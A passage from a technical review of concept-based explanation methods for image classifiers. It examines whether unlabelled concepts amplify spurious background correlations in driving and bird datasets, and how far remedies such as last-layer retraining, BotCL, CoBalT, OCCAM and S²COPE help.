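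Chen and colleagues treat a strong link between concepts that are seldom active together as a sign of a shortcut, but they also adjust links for joint activity because such a link may be accidental. Editing the graffiti concept in pictures of freight cars and checking whether the score for "freight car" falls would help to distinguish a shortcut from an accidental link.

Their editing experiment on Waterbirds is better evidence about backgrounds. They compared the circuits for training pictures with water to those for training pictures with land, treated concepts that appeared in only one of the two as background, and set those concepts to their average values. The accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier on waterbirds in front of land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, while its accuracy on landbirds in front of land fell from 0.98 to 0.95. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen active concepts lowered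 the waterbird accuracy to 0.22. So the background concepts did influence the predictions, although the researchers had to know in advance which pictures had water and which had land.

On dashboard pictures, the automatic rule could miss the shortcut. The rule depends on the spurious feature being rare in the dataset, and Chen and colleagues combined three datasets to make it rarer. If most pictures labelled "stop" show large junctions, "junction look" will be both strongly linked to stopping and often active, so the rule would classify it as causal. To catch the error, someone would have to add pictures of red lights on plain roads and green lights at junctions, the same pictures a background-swap test needs.

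## Whether concept learning makes spurious correlations worse

Sinha and Zhang claim that learning concepts without labels amplifies problems that ordinary training already has. This is a comparative claim, but the tests for background dependence examine one network at a time. Sinha and Zhang also don't define amplification, which could mean a larger loss of accuracy, a representation that holds more information about the background and less about the object, or more harm because people trust the explanation.

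### Three meanings of "amplify"

| Meaning | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger loss of accuracy | A concept network and an ordinary one, with the same training pictures, starting features and background shift | The concept network loses more points |
| More of the representation given to the background | Linear classifiers that try to read the background and the object from each network's features | The object is harder to read from the concept layer, and the background is not |
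| More harm through trust | People decide when to rely on equally biased networks, with or without a concept explanation | People with the explanation rely on the network more often when it is wrong |

For the first comparison, let $a$ be a network's accuracy on pictures like its training pictures, and $a'$ its accuracy after the background shift. The amplification is

$$(a_{\text{concept}}-a'_{\text{concept}})-(a_{\text{ordinary}}-a'_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

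If the ordinary network falls from 90% to 70% and the concept network from 84% to 60%, the amplification is 4 points. If the concept network falls only to 66%, the amplification is −2 points. The concept network is still less accurate after the shift, but only because it started lower. Such cases are likely, since Sinha and Zhang also report that unlabelled concept models tend to be more interpretable but less accurate. A careful test would add a third network, with the same narrow layer as the concept network but none of its extra losses, to show whether the layer or the losses cause any difference.

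For the second comparison, the accuracy with which a linear classifier can predict the background from the whole layer is a better measure than the number of background concepts. The number is unreliable because a SENN can mix its concepts without changing any prediction, and mixing changes the number but not the classifier's accuracy. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) applied this measure to ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds. The classifier predicted the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%, roughly the same as for the type of bird. Ordinary networks therefore already contain a lot of information about the background, so any amplification by concept learning would have to appear mainly as a loss of information about the bird.

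Both networks would also need the same training routine. When Izmailov and colleagues erased random blocks from the training pictures, the bird became harder to identify from the network's features. They suggest this happened because a block can easily cover the whole bird but rarely covers the whole background.

### The argument for amplification

Sinha and Zhang give only a brief reason for their claim. A fuller argument has four premises:

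1. The training data are biased, so the background goes with the label.
2. Only the task defines the concepts.
3. A narrow concept layer keeps few features, and the background crowds out the decisive object.
4. The prediction must pass through that layer.

If all four hold, a concept network loses the object, while an ordinary network may keep it.

Biased data can't explain a difference between a concept network and an ordinary network, because both train on the same pictures. The lack of concept labels can't explain it either, because the ordinary network has none. Sinha and Zhang contrast flexible, task-dependent concepts with the fixed concepts of a CBM. That contrast is a reason to expect unlabelled concepts to follow the background more than labelled ones do, but not to expect a concept network to do worse than an ordinary one.

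Losses other than the task loss also shape the concepts. SENN is trained to reconstruct the image from its concepts, and M-SENN's discriminator is trained to match concepts with images. Both losses can favour the scene, and an ordinary classifier has neither. They may be a better reason than the survey's to expect concept learning to amplify spurious correlations, but nobody has isolated their effect on driving images.

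In a CBM, the prediction must pass through the concepts, but in a SENN, information about a traffic light can also reach the prediction through the weights. A SENN could therefore be as robust as an ordinary network and still give a worse explanation.

Most of the argument therefore depends on the assumption that a narrow layer loses information about the decisive object that an ordinary network keeps in its features.

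### What ordinary networks keep

There is good evidence that ordinary networks often retain information about the object. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 models on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the pictures, and another model on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures and on test pictures with the background replaced by grey.

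| Training pictures | Test pictures with backgrounds | Test pictures on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any mismatched backgrounds misclassified most of the worst group, yet it recognised the same kinds of bird almost perfectly when the background was removed. It had learned the features it needed, but they had too little influence on its predictions.

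Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of amplification, because part of a drop can come from unfamiliar clutter in the test pictures. In the last row, the network was trained only on birds against grey, so it could not have learned a link between birds and backgrounds from those pictures. Its worst-group accuracy was still about 20 points lower when the test pictures had backgrounds.

Kirichenko and colleagues then kept the features fixed and retrained only the last layer, on a small set of pictures in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The best rival method, group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group, reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy.

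Izmailov and colleagues found that group DRO's advantage also comes mostly from the last layer. In their runs, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and group DRO gave 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, the ordinarily trained one reached 91.1% and the group DRO one 90.0%.

However, Waterbirds may make the features look more durable than they are. Networks for this dataset are usually pretrained on ImageNet, where they already learn about birds. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer, and got 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. With a larger network, ConvNext Large, training on Waterbirds raised this accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.3%. So the good features were mostly there before the biased training began. Networks that started from random weights were not competitive on Waterbirds.

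Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues addresses this objection. They trained small networks on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, which served as an easy cue, and the object that determined the label in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. A linear classifier could still identify the bottom object from the networks' features if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the pictures, the classifier could identify the car or truck too.

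A few exceptions in the training data can therefore preserve a difficult feature, though they don't guarantee it. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge earlier artificial examples in which networks failed to represent some useful features at all.

Later studies report limits to retraining the last layer. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) included medical data and found that retraining can improve results for the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), the method works only if the model has learned both the decisive and the spurious features during ordinary training.

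According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the decisive feature well only if that feature has much less noise than the spurious one. Noise here means the variation in the labels that can't be predicted even from perfect knowledge of the feature. If the decisive feature has more noise than the spurious one, ordinary training can make the features worse.

A red light should meet this condition easily, because it determines the correct action more reliably than the junction's appearance does. But BDD-OIA's labels describe whole clips, so if the light changes during a clip, the label may not match the frame the network receives. The junction looks the same throughout, so its link with the label is unaffected. These label errors could make an ordinary network learn the light poorly too.

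*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) identifies a further limit, which is that many networks average their features over all positions in the picture before the last layer, mixing object and surroundings. On photographs combined with handwritten digits as a spurious cue, the paper measures how much predictions depend on the photograph instead of the digit. Retraining the last layer partly fixed the problem, raising the score from 69.9% to 81.6%. M-SENN starts from a single list of numbers for the whole scene, so its features may also mix object and surroundings before concept learning begins.

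### What a narrow layer loses

Ordinary networks keep information about the object, but narrow layers may keep it too. Koh and colleagues compared networks with and without a narrow layer on two tasks, using no concept labels, and the layer barely changed the error on either. For 200 bird species, the error was 17.5% with a layer of 112 units and 17.3% without it. For knee X-rays, it was 0.441 with a layer of ten units and 0.443 without it.

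However, the test pictures had the same kinds of background as the training pictures, and a network that distinguishes 200 bird species has to keep many details of the birds. Predicting four driving actions requires much less detail. M-SENN keeps only seven active concepts per picture, and a few facts about the scene may be enough to predict the actions fairly well.

In the closest evidence from driving, M-SENN recovered BDD-OIA's human reasons much less well than Sawada and Nakamura's CBM did. Both models start from the same detector features, so those features apparently contain information about the reasons that M-SENN's concepts don't capture. The gap could also arise because unlabelled units are hard to match to named reasons. A cleaner test would train one linear classifier to predict the light's colour from the 2,048 detector features and another to predict it from M-SENN's 30 concepts.

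Even if the concepts leave out the light, accuracy may fall no more than in an ordinary network. In the earlier example, the best rule on the training pictures is to follow the context whenever it disagrees with the light. The table shows what happens when the context stops being informative, before and after retraining the last layer on suitable pictures.

| Features that reach the last layer | Accuracy after the shift | After retraining the last layer |
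|---|---|---|
| Context only | 50% | 50% |
| Context and light | 50% | 78.8% |

Both networks fail equally at first, but an engineer can repair the second one easily because the information about the light is still available. A narrow layer may therefore do harm by making a biased network harder to fix, and a test that only measures accuracy right after the shift would miss this.

A SENN may avoid even this drawback, because an engineer could retrain the network that computes its weights. Its predictions might then depend on the light even though its list of concepts still contained only scenery.

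### Bird species on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on background shift. They made a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. In the training pictures, each of the 200 species had its own kind of scene, such as forest paths for black-billed cuckoos. They reassigned the scenes in the test pictures, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops. TravelingBirds is harsher than Waterbirds, where some training pictures break the link between bird and background.

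The table also gives the errors on the original photographs, and it includes a CBM for each of the three training methods.

| Model | Species error, original photographs | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, original photographs | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
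| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The standard model was the most accurate on the original photographs and the least accurate on TravelingBirds. The difference between a model's accuracy on the two datasets overstates the effect of changing the scenes, because the TravelingBirds pictures are also composites. Comparing models on TravelingBirds alone is sounder, and there the CBMs' error rates were 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the standard model's.

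Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to many species sharing each concept. Suppose 50 of the 200 species have black wings. A unit that responded only to forest paths would detect black wings in just one of those species, so the wings themselves are a much better cue. However, each training scene still identifies a species, and the labels give all birds of a species the same attributes, so a network could in principle memorise which 50 kinds of scene go with black wings. That is harder than learning to see a wing, but the concept errors suggest that the CBMs didn't ignore the scenes entirely. They got 6.9% of the 112 attributes wrong, or about eight per bird, compared with three or four on the original photographs.

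This advantage would probably be smaller in driving, because a "red light" label appears mostly with junctions, while a "black wing" label appears with dozens of unrelated scenes. Koh and colleagues warn that the result depends on the concepts and the shift, and they wouldn't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

The result is weaker evidence about amplification than it seems. Koh and colleagues' standard model has the same narrow layer as the CBMs and lacks only the concept labels, so the experiment measures the benefit of labelling a narrow layer. Measuring the effect of the layer itself would require TravelingBirds results for the network without it, but they report that network only on the original photographs.

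Koh and colleagues also couldn't test SENN, which learns concepts without labels, on the bird pictures because its standard implementation needed too much memory. In their knee X-ray test, SENN captured the doctors' features about as badly as an ordinary network did. This is some evidence against amplification in the second sense, but the test involved no background shift.

No experiment described so far trains an unlabelled concept model and a matched ordinary network on Waterbirds or similar pictures and then changes the backgrounds. C-SENN had a higher F1 than a weak network without concepts, but that test had no background shift, so it can't substitute for the matched comparison. It is unclear whether anyone has run that comparison elsewhere.

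### Labelled concepts that stray from their objects

Two studies that Sinha and Zhang describe suggest that human labels don't keep concepts on their objects, and so that the survey's contrast between flexible and fixed concepts is less sharp than it seems. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found that saliency maps for the concepts of CBMs included irrelevant parts of the background as well as the places where the concepts were. In the study by Raman and colleagues, CBMs still gave values for concepts that were covered up.

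Saliency maps are weak evidence of what a concept depends on. Covering the object is a better test, but it doesn't show that the remaining signal came from the background. A network trained on labels like those Koh and colleagues used for birds should learn to infer hidden parts from visible ones. They cleaned their labels by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings", even when its wings were out of view. Training on these labels rewards a network for recognising a crow by its beak and reporting black wings.

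The same habit would be dangerous with a traffic light, because the rest of a junction doesn't reliably indicate the light's colour in the way that the rest of a crow indicates its wings. A "red light" unit that stayed active after someone covered the light could be responding to stopped cars, pedestrians crossing or the junction itself, and only further edits would show which.

Labels therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it. The concept errors on TravelingBirds also support this conclusion, as does Schwalbe and colleagues' finding that concepts trained on exact object outlines still varied with the scene.

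### When a background concept is an accurate report

One reply to the survey is that a background concept may be useful. If a network relies on junctions, an explanation that lists "junction" is correct, and an engineer is better off knowing. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. They argue that if a car hasn't learned to separate red lights from green ones, this "would never be an issue" for explainability, because the failure would show why the car didn't stop.

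CW-Net takes an already trained motion planner, which scores 146 candidate routes and picks the best. It replaces the planner's last layer with a classifier for eight or ten labelled concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and a new scoring layer that receives only the concept values. The rest of the planner stays frozen. In simulation, the driving scores changed by less than 1%, even though the concept classifier was poor (23% precision, 77% recall). So in this case a very narrow layer did little harm to performance, at least without a deliberate shift.

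Two road tests support the idea that an odd explanation can be correct. In the first, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The concept "approaching stopped vehicle" had risen just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place and the concept rose again.

In the second case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the cyclist concept stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious. This caution was justified because the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen routes on which the car would have hit this one. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car.

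The cyclist test also shows how much work it takes to verify a report. The classifier hardly ever recognised cyclists on held-out data either, and Kenny and colleagues mention too few training examples and an ineffective loss as possible reasons. The concept reading alone couldn't show whether the planner ignored cyclists or the classifier had failed to learn the concept.

Their remark about red and green lights is hypothetical. CW-Net's concept for traffic lights means only that the car is near one, so its display could not have revealed confusion about the colour. The planner also receives a list of detected objects instead of a camera image, so its concepts can't follow scenery as M-SENN's might. More importantly, CW-Net's concepts are named in advance. If a unit named "red light" is active at a green light, something is visibly wrong. If an unlabelled unit is active at both, there is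 no name to contradict, and a person who later names it after seeing only its strongest examples may well choose "red light".

In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in words. For each unit, they collected the 64 detections that activated it most in a set of everyday photographs. One unit responded to hands and was often active when the detector reported a knife or a mobile phone, even when the object was unclear or absent. They suggest that the detector sometimes uses the hand as a shortcut for detecting these objects.

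The detector was already trained, so the autoencoder can't have caused this behavior. But the evidence consists of the images that activate the unit most strongly, and hands would appear near knives and phones in any collection of photographs. Nandigramwar and colleagues don't report switching the unit off. The case would be much stronger if switching it off in pictures of empty hands stopped the detector from detecting knives.

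The reply works best for concepts like this one, which are found in a network after training. It doesn't settle the question for a SENN, which learns its concepts and predictions together. Its "junction" concept could accurately reflect a dependence that an ordinary network trained on the same pictures would not have had, so the explanation could be accurate even if the model is more biased.

### Whether explanations make people trust too much

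The limited evidence on trust suggests that explanations make people more cautious. Kenny and colleagues showed 120 people videos of three incidents from their road tests. Half saw the concept explanation, and half saw a general statement that the car had learned from human drivers. Everyone then rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, with the safety driver's first, mistaken account of each incident. The average was 3.37 with the concept explanation and 5.46 without it. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog classifiers, unwarned participants also rated a biased model lower when they had an explanation, but they didn't reject the model.

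The conditions in Kenny and colleagues' study favoured explanations, because the researchers had already investigated the incidents and each explanation contradicted the mistaken account that people were rating. Participants only gave opinions, so the study doesn't show whether they would have taken the wheel at the right moment. Only the safety driver in the cyclist test changed how they used the car.

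Neither study tested an explanation that was reassuring but wrong. Suppose a car stops at a red light and its display shows "red light", but the unit with that label responds to the junction. The explanation matches what the driver sees, so the driver has no reason to doubt it. To find out whether it does harm, researchers would have to let drivers get used to such a display, then bring the car to a red light away from any junction and measure whether they brake as quickly as drivers of the same car without the display.

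## Ways to make concepts follow the objects, and how well they worked

Pictures and task labels don't determine what an unlabelled concept will stand for, so any remedy has to add other information. This can range from a general preference for tidy concepts to a person's label for every red light. Remedies that add more information save less work compared with labelling the concepts in the first place.

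Sinha and Zhang list three remedies for spurious correlation in unlabelled concepts: C-SENN, which gets extra information from an object detector; DiSENN, a variant of SENN; and a method of causal analysis. The last two don't seem to have been developed as remedies for background bias.

### DiSENN and causal graphs

DiSENN came out of a student project. Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, set out to reproduce the original SENN results and then extended the model. As Sinha and Zhang describe it, a variational autoencoder first splits the picture into separate factors, which then guide the concepts. The usual loss for such an autoencoder is

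$$\mathcal{L}=\text{reconstruction error}+\beta\sum_i\tfrac12\big(m_i^2+s_i^2-1-\ln s_i^2\big).$$

For each concept $i$, the encoder outputs a mean $m_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$ instead of a single value. A concept that doesn't depend on the picture has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its penalty is zero. A concept with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.82, whatever it stands for. Keeping it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than $\beta$ times that penalty. A concept for the layout of the road can improve much more of the reconstruction than one for a traffic light, so this loss is likely to favour concepts that describe the scene.

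The penalty also favours concepts that vary independently. Red lights and junctions don't, so a model that represents both correctly pays extra for it.

Sinha and Zhang present DiSENN as a response to the dominance of spurious features. But the project's code page lists two other weaknesses of SENN: it rarely gives good explanations, and making the explanations stable reduces accuracy more than its creators reported. An autoencoder might improve the explanations, but that would not be evidence that it makes concepts follow objects.

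*Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues, 2023) infers a causal graph from a trained network by intervening on paths through its hidden layers and recording how the prediction changes. Sinha and Zhang wrongly describe this method as using predefined causal graphs to reduce spurious correlation in unsupervised concept learning. The paper does discuss spurious correlations, but as something that misleads other explanation methods.

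Something that causes a network's decision need not be a cause in the world. If a driving network stops because of "junction look", an accurate causal graph of the network should include "junction look". The graph would help an engineer find this shortcut, and Ahmad and colleagues suggest model repair as one use, but drawing the graph does not remove the shortcut.

### BotCL's self-supervised concepts

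*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces BotCL, which learns its concepts together with the task, as SENN does. Each concept is a learned pattern, and an attention step searches the picture for places that match it. BotCL converts the total match into a value between 0 and 1. A single layer with fixed weights makes the prediction from these values alone, so information about a traffic light can't reach the prediction without passing through the concepts, as it can in a SENN.

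One extra loss makes the regions that activate a concept look alike across pictures, and a second makes the regions for different concepts look different. A background concept, such as asphalt with zebra stripes, could satisfy both.

For photographs, Wang and colleagues add a contrastive loss. They rescale the concept values $t$ to $\hat t=2t-1$, so that an absent concept counts as −1, and compare pairs of pictures. With $\sigma$ for the function that turns any number into a probability, the loss for a pair is $-\log J$, where

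$$J=\begin{cases}\sigma(\hat t^\top\hat t') & \text{if the pictures have the same label,}\\[2pt]1-\sigma(\hat t^\top\hat t') & \text{if they don't.}\end{cases}$$

They call this self-supervision, although it uses the class labels. In the earlier driving example, the context agreed with the correct action in 89.2% of pictures, and the network's reading of the light agreed in 78.8%. Suppose there is one concept, and it is either fully present or fully absent. The loss is 0.31 when the concept relates a pair correctly (same value for the same label, different values for different labels) and 1.31 when it doesn't. A context concept relates 80.7% of pairs correctly, for an average loss of 0.51. A light concept relates 66.6% correctly, for an average of 0.65. Training with this loss would therefore favour the context, for the same reason that training with the task loss does.

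Wang and colleagues compared their model's accuracy with that of SENN and a ResNet-18 with no concept layer. The table gives the accuracy percentages for 200 bird species and the first 200 classes of ImageNet.

| Model | Birds | ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 73.1 | 78.6 |
| SENN | 64.2 | 67.3 |
| BotCL with a reconstruction loss | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| BotCL with the contrastive loss | 74.0 | 79.5 |

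Both versions of BotCL have the same concept layer, so the accuracy gap between them is probably due to their different losses. The version trained to redraw the picture was about five points less accurate than the contrastive version on birds and more than seven points less accurate on ImageNet, which fits the argument that redrawing and recognising need different information. With the contrastive loss, the narrow concept layer reduced accuracy only when there were more than 200 classes.

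The concepts also look better than those of the driving models. For a yellow-headed blackbird, the five most important ones covered parts such as the head, wing, back and feet, so concepts learned without labels can evidently follow the object. But telling 200 species apart requires details of the bird, and a species' usual surroundings are a poor substitute. These accuracy tests didn't change the backgrounds, so they don't show what BotCL would do if the surroundings were a good substitute, as in driving. Koh and colleagues' TravelingBirds pictures would be an obvious way to test this.

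The small size of some objects would be another obstacle. Wang and colleagues shrink each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and then crop it. In the shrunken photograph, the traffic light from the earlier example would be 4 pixels wide and 18 high.

### Pictures from a second domain

Sinha and colleagues add pictures instead of a new preference. They train a SENN-like model on a large "source" set and a smaller "target" set that shows the same classes under different conditions. A contrastive loss makes the concept values similar for altered versions of the same picture. Another loss ties the two sets together through a prototype for each class, which here means a list of typical concept values. After each training step, the prototype for class $c$ becomes

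$$C_c=\mu\,\bar F_c^{\,\text{source}}+(1-\mu)\,\bar F_c^{\,\text{target}},$$

where $\bar F_c$ is the average of the concept values over a sample of pictures of that class, and $\mu$ sets how much the source counts. The loss penalises pictures whose concepts are far from their prototype.

Suppose the source pictures come from a city and the target pictures from country roads. In pictures labelled "stop", the "junction look" concept averages 0.9 in the city and 0.1 in the country. With $\mu=0.5$, its prototype is 0.5, so a typical picture from either place has a squared error of 0.16. A red-light concept that averages 0.8 in both places has an error of zero for a typical picture, so the loss now favours it without any concept labels.

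This works only because the country roads break the link between junctions and stopping. If the second set came from another city with the same large junctions, "junction look" would average 0.9 in both sets and incur no penalty. The method also requires class labels for the target pictures, and someone has to choose a suitable second domain, which is difficult without knowing the shortcut.

Sinha and colleagues report that, on four datasets, their model's concepts were more consistent within a class and the model adapted better to new domains. These results are encouraging, but domains differ in lighting, style and camera as well as background, so better adaptation doesn't show that the concepts rely less on the background.

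### Separating the objects first

Some methods assume that a picture is made of separate objects. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, CoBalT, which finds concepts without labels and uses them to rebalance the training data. CoBalT builds on object-centric learning, in which a network learns to describe a scene as a handful of separate parts. Parts that recur across pictures become concepts.

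Suppose junctions appear in 90% of the pictures labelled "stop" and 20% of those labelled "forward". Rebalancing makes training draw each "stop" picture without a junction nine times as often as each one with a junction, and each "forward" picture with a junction four times as often as each one without. Junctions then appear in half the pictures drawn for each label, so they no longer help to predict the action.

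Arefin and colleagues describe their results on standard benchmarks as "superior or competitive" compared with the best existing methods, without using labels for the groups that the shortcut affects. Their unlabelled concepts help to reduce spurious correlation, which counts against a general claim that such concepts amplify it. However, these concepts determine which pictures the network trains on, whereas a SENN uses its concepts to make the prediction.

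Rebalancing could also go wrong in driving. If it were applied to "red light" in the same way as to "junction", it would favour the few "forward" pictures that show a red light. Many of those are probably labelling errors or show lights for another lane, so the network would learn to ignore a cue it needs. Without further information, a background concept and a decisive one have much the same statistics.

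In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that networks no longer need to learn to separate objects in this way, because segmentation models, which outline the things in a picture, already do it well. The one they tested, HQES, was trained on 151,000 pictures from two segmentation datasets. On artificial scenes with 11 to 23 objects each, its outlines had an average overlap score of 63.8, compared with 29.9 for the best object-centric method.

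The OCCAM procedure requires no new training. It outlines every object, puts each on a plain grey background (or marks it in an extra image channel), and classifies each resulting image separately. It then has to pick the object the picture is about, and it keeps the classifier's answer for that object.

Removing the background raised accuracy on every benchmark tested. Accuracy reached 100% on UrbanCars, which tests whether a model can recognise cars despite misleading surroundings, and nearly 100% on Waterbirds. On a harder set of objects in unusual scenes, the best result was 78.5% with outlines from HQES and 71.5% with outlines from an object-centric method. LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, reached 73.3%.

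Rubinstein and colleagues stress that these figures show what is possible if the right object is chosen. They choose the object in two ways. The first uses how uncertain several classifiers are. The second picks the object that gives the correct label the highest probability, so it needs the correct label, which nobody would know in practice. Suppose the correct label is "waterbird", and the bird gives it a probability of 0.4 while a puddle gives it 0.7. The second method picks the puddle, and the answer counts as correct. They offer this method only as a way to find out whether errors come from the outlines or from the choice of object.

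Choosing a single object makes sense for a photograph of a bird. At a junction, the correct action may depend on a light, a pedestrian and an open lane together, and only one of three visible lights may face the car. If a light is outlined on a grey background, the image no longer shows which lane it belongs to, as in Xu and colleagues' test with objects alone. A driving model would have to keep all the objects and their positions, and then it would again have to learn which of them matter. C-SENN's masks don't determine which objects matter either.

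### Removing concepts that go with errors

The 2026 method from Vitry and colleagues leaves the network as it is and looks for spurious concepts to switch off. It picks them out using the network's mistakes on a separate set of pictures with class labels, without relying on a person or a language model to judge which concepts are spurious.

After they have split the network's activity into concepts, they take each misclassified picture and ask what small change in activity would correct it. If $a$ is the activity and $L$ the loss for the correct label, the changed activity is

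$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_aL,$$

with $d$ for the size of the step. Then they check which concepts have appeared or disappeared.

Take the class "stop". A car that drives through a red light on a plain road has missed a stop, and if the network relies on junctions, the correction adds "junction look". At a green light where the car stops for no reason, the correction removes it. The bias score of concept $k$ is the average of two rates,

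$$S_k=\tfrac12\big(E_k^{\text{missed}}+E_k^{\text{false}}\big),$$

where $E_k^{\text{missed}}$ is the net share of missed stops in which the correction switches the concept on, and $E_k^{\text{false}}$ is the net share of false stops in which it switches the concept off. If the shares are 70% and 60%, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat anything above 0.55 as a bias and subtract it from the activity of every new picture before the last layer makes its prediction.

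The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender. The last column shows accuracy after removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

| Network | Before | Bias concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| Digits with misleading colours | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
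| Digits with random colours | 88.3 | 82.4 | 79.3 |

The random removals make the first two results convincing because they show that the score picks out something specific. On Waterbirds, the removed concepts were easy to recognise, and an image classifier gave them names such as "bamboo" and "wave". Average accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%.

Vitry and colleagues suspect that, for the digits, colour and shape share the same concepts, so removing the colour also removed part of the shape. The network in the last row had no colour shortcut, but the method still removed something, and the network's worst-group accuracy fell by about six points. An engineer who doesn't know whether a network has a shortcut should therefore compare its accuracy before and after applying the method, on pictures that break the suspected link.

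Removing concepts helped on Waterbirds, but the result is still far below the 92.9% reached by retraining the last layer on balanced groups. That figure is for a larger network, though, and the retraining requires group labels. Removing concepts is appealing because it needs neither group labels nor retraining.

Small objects could cause a more basic failure. The score relies on the assumption that when the network misses a class, it has detected the decisive evidence and lacks only the spurious support. This assumption fails if the network doesn't detect a distant red light. The correction might then add "red light", and where the network stopped because it mistook a green light for a red one, the correction might remove "red light". The concept would then get a high bias score even though it is the one worth keeping.

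The method also needs plenty of informative mistakes, and BDD-OIA's busy streets would probably supply few red lights on plain roads.

### Judging concepts that have names

A concept is easier to judge when it has a name. *Discover and Cure* (2023) uses a ready-made bank of named concepts, each with example pictures. During training, it repeatedly divides the data into different subsets and treats a concept as spurious if its influence on a class is unstable across them. In the paper's example, the concept "bed" is spurious for cats, so the method mixes pictures of beds into the pictures of dogs.

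This approach relies on a lot of human knowledge, because it can't find a shortcut that is missing from the bank. Stability is also an imperfect guide, because "junction" will look as dependable as "red light" if large junctions coincide with stopping in every part of the data. Mixing pictures of junctions into the "forward" class would help only if none of those junctions had a red light.

S²COPE doesn't need a bank. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, have a vision-language model write 16 descriptions of each unlabelled picture. CLIP then scores how well each description picks out its own picture from a batch of 1,300:

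$$R(c,x)=\log\frac{\exp(t_c^\top v_x/\tau)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(t_c^\top v_{x'}/\tau)}.$$

Here $t_c$ and $v_x$ are CLIP's features for the description and the picture, and the sum is over the whole batch. Training then makes the model more likely to write descriptions like those that scored well, and the cycle repeats ten times. On eight datasets, from birds to galaxies, a simple classifier that used the resulting phrases as concepts was on average 7.37 points more accurate than the best of four earlier concept methods.

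The score is a contrastive loss, so it rewards whatever makes a picture distinctive. If "red light" fits 400 pictures in the batch equally well and no others, it scores about −6.0, while "bakery beside a zebra crossing", which fits two, scores −0.7. Xiang and colleagues find that the concepts improve with training, as judged by ten volunteers and a language model, but they told both to disregard the background. In both sample questions they print from the study, every competing description mentions the surroundings.

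S²COPE puts the background into words so that someone can act on it, but it doesn't steer concepts away from the background. Xiang and colleagues tried it on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured calibration patches appear only beside benign ones. A network can learn that a patch means "benign", and would then overlook a melanoma with a patch next to it. Without any hint about the patches, the model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture".

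To turn the phrases into a filter, they ranked groups of similar concepts by how well each group identified pictures from the collection with patches, and kept the top ten. This step used labels showing which pictures came from that collection. They removed the 6,463 training pictures that the filter flagged and retrained the classifier. Then they pasted patches onto pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had got right. The classifier got 74.9% of these pictures wrong before the filtering and 59.9% after it.

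The drop is real but hard to interpret. All the pictures with patches were benign, and the filter was 95.5% precise, so roughly 6,200 of the removed pictures must have been benign lesions. Removing them made malignant lesions a larger share of the training data, which by itself would make the classifier less likely to predict "benign". Xiang and colleagues report no comparison in which they removed the same number of benign pictures without patches. The filter also missed about a sixth of the pictures with patches, which may partly explain why most of the errors remained.

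Finding spurious concepts is therefore better established than correcting them. For a driving model, a list that included "wide junction with zebra crossing" would show an engineer where to look. Someone who knows how to drive would still have to decide that this phrase is spurious for "stop" and that "red light above the lane" isn't.

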